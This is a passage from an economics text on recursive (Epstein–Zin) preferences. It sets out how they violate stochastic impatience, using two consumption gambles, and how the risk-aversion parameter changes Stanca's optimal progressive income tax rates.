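| Gamble A | Consumption rises by 20% for ever, starting today | Consumption rises by 10% for ever, starting next year |
| Gamble B | Consumption rises by 10% for ever, starting today | Consumption rises by 20% for ever, starting next year |

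Both gambles involve the same increases, dates and probabilities. Gamble A pairs the larger increase with the earlier date, and Dillenberger and colleagues call a preference for it stochastic impatience. Their definition applies to any two prizes, any two dates and any duration, and includes reductions in consumption. Under expected discounted utility, stochastic impatience is equivalent to ordinary impatience.

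As in the earlier example of a large and a small prize, A has higher average lifetime utility than B but also a wider spread, so with ψ fixed, a person whose γ is high enough chooses B. If her γ is far below 1/ψ, she prefers a wider spread, and the corresponding problem arises with reductions in consumption.

Dillenberger and colleagues prove that Epstein–Zin utility satisfies stochastic impatience in only two cases: γ is at least 1/ψ and both are below 1, or γ is at most 1/ψ and both are above 1. Every application they know of violates it, because γ is above both 1/ψ and 1. The exponential form satisfies stochastic impatience only if the range of period utilities is small enough. That range is unlimited with logarithmic utility, which Thomas Tallarini used in his 2000 study of business cycles.

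The violation can be small. With γ = 10, ψ = 1.5 and an annual discount factor of 0.976, gamble A is as good as a sure and permanent rise of 13.77 per cent starting today, and gamble B is as good as one of 13.79 per cent. An additive person with the same ψ prefers A, which is as good as a rise of 14.80 per cent, to B, which is as good as one of 14.68 per cent. Few people could detect either difference by introspection.

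A preference for B also may not be a mistake. Gamble B pairs bad luck about the date with good luck about the size of the prize. Correlation aversion is a liking for this kind of compensation, so anyone who accepts it has a reason to allow some choices of B. A person who chooses B when the delay is short gives up very little. The axiom is more persuasive when the dates are far apart, because choosing B then means giving up many years of the larger increase to reduce the spread.

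Dillenberger and colleagues cite evidence for stochastic impatience from Lanier and colleagues' experiment, in which payments were eight weeks apart. They also suggest the choice between gambles such as A and B as a test. Someone who chooses B has risk aversion well above 1/ψ, and the experimenter can learn this from one question without estimating either parameter.

There are two possible responses. One is to use Selden and Stux's formula, which satisfies stochastic impatience and separates the two attitudes, but a person who applies it afresh at each date can abandon her own plans. The other is to explain high stock returns without so much risk aversion. If investors distrust their estimates of the odds, hold mistaken beliefs about returns or are slow to adjust their portfolios, a model that ignores this will overstate γ. Gambles A and B have known odds, so a dislike of unknown odds would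 not affect the choice between them. Replacing expected utility with probability weighting or disappointment aversion does not help, because the usual versions of these models also violate stochastic impatience. Epstein and colleagues find that disappointment aversion also raises the timing premium, roughly doubling it when growth is independent over time and they match the two models on one month's risk.

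### Income tax

The choice of model and parameters can change policy advice. Stanca's result on progressive taxes comes from his version of a model by Roland Bénabou, in which families cannot fully insure or borrow. Parents choose how much to work and how much to spend on their children's education. A child's human capital depends on that spending, the parents' human capital and the child's innate ability, which is random.

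The government sets disposable income according to

ŷ = y^(1−τ) × ỹ^τ,

where y is a family's market income, ỹ is the income at which a family neither pays tax nor receives a subsidy, and τ measures progressivity. A family with twice the break-even income pays a share 1 − 2^(−τ) of its income in tax, which is 22 per cent if τ is 0.35 and 30 per cent if τ is 0.52. A higher τ insures families against bad luck in ability but weakens the incentives to work and to pay for education.

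Stanca compares the best τ when a child's ability is unrelated to the parents' with the best τ when 60 per cent of any deviation in log ability passes to the next generation. With additive utility, it rises only from 33 to 35 per cent, according to a 2009 paper by Park that he cites. With recursive utility, γ = 10 and ψ = 1, he finds that it rises from 45 to 52 per cent. He attributes the stronger response to correlation aversion.

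The two pairs of figures differ partly because they come from different sources. Stanca's welfare formula includes additive utility as the case γ = 1. Evaluating it with his other parameters gives the following optimal rates.

| Risk aversion | Ability not inherited | 60% of ability inherited |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (additive) | 36% | 42% |
| γ = 2 | 37% | 43% |
| γ = 10 | 45% | 52% |

On this calculation, inherited ability raises the best tax rate by about 6 percentage points whether utility is additive or recursive. In the formula, inheritance matters only through the long-run variance of ability, which is 56 per cent higher when 60 per cent of a deviation is inherited. Raising the variance of uninherited ability by 56 per cent would have the same effect, so the tax results do not isolate the attitude to dependence.

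The difference in level remains, since γ = 10 raises the best rate by 9 or 10 points in both columns. Bad luck lasts in this model even when ability is not inherited, because parents with little human capital raise children with less of it. A family with γ = 10 is much more averse to that risk, which progressive taxes reduce. Raising τ from 0.35 to 0.52 increases mobility only modestly, lowering Stanca's measure of how strongly a family's human capital persists from 0.788 to 0.775.

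With γ = 2, which is close to the values that fit Rohde and Yu's comparison of offsetting and independent payments, the best tax rates are within about a percentage point of those under additive utility. The case for the steeper taxes therefore depends on whether γ = 10, a value economists chose to fit asset returns, also describes parents' attitudes to the risks their descendants face.
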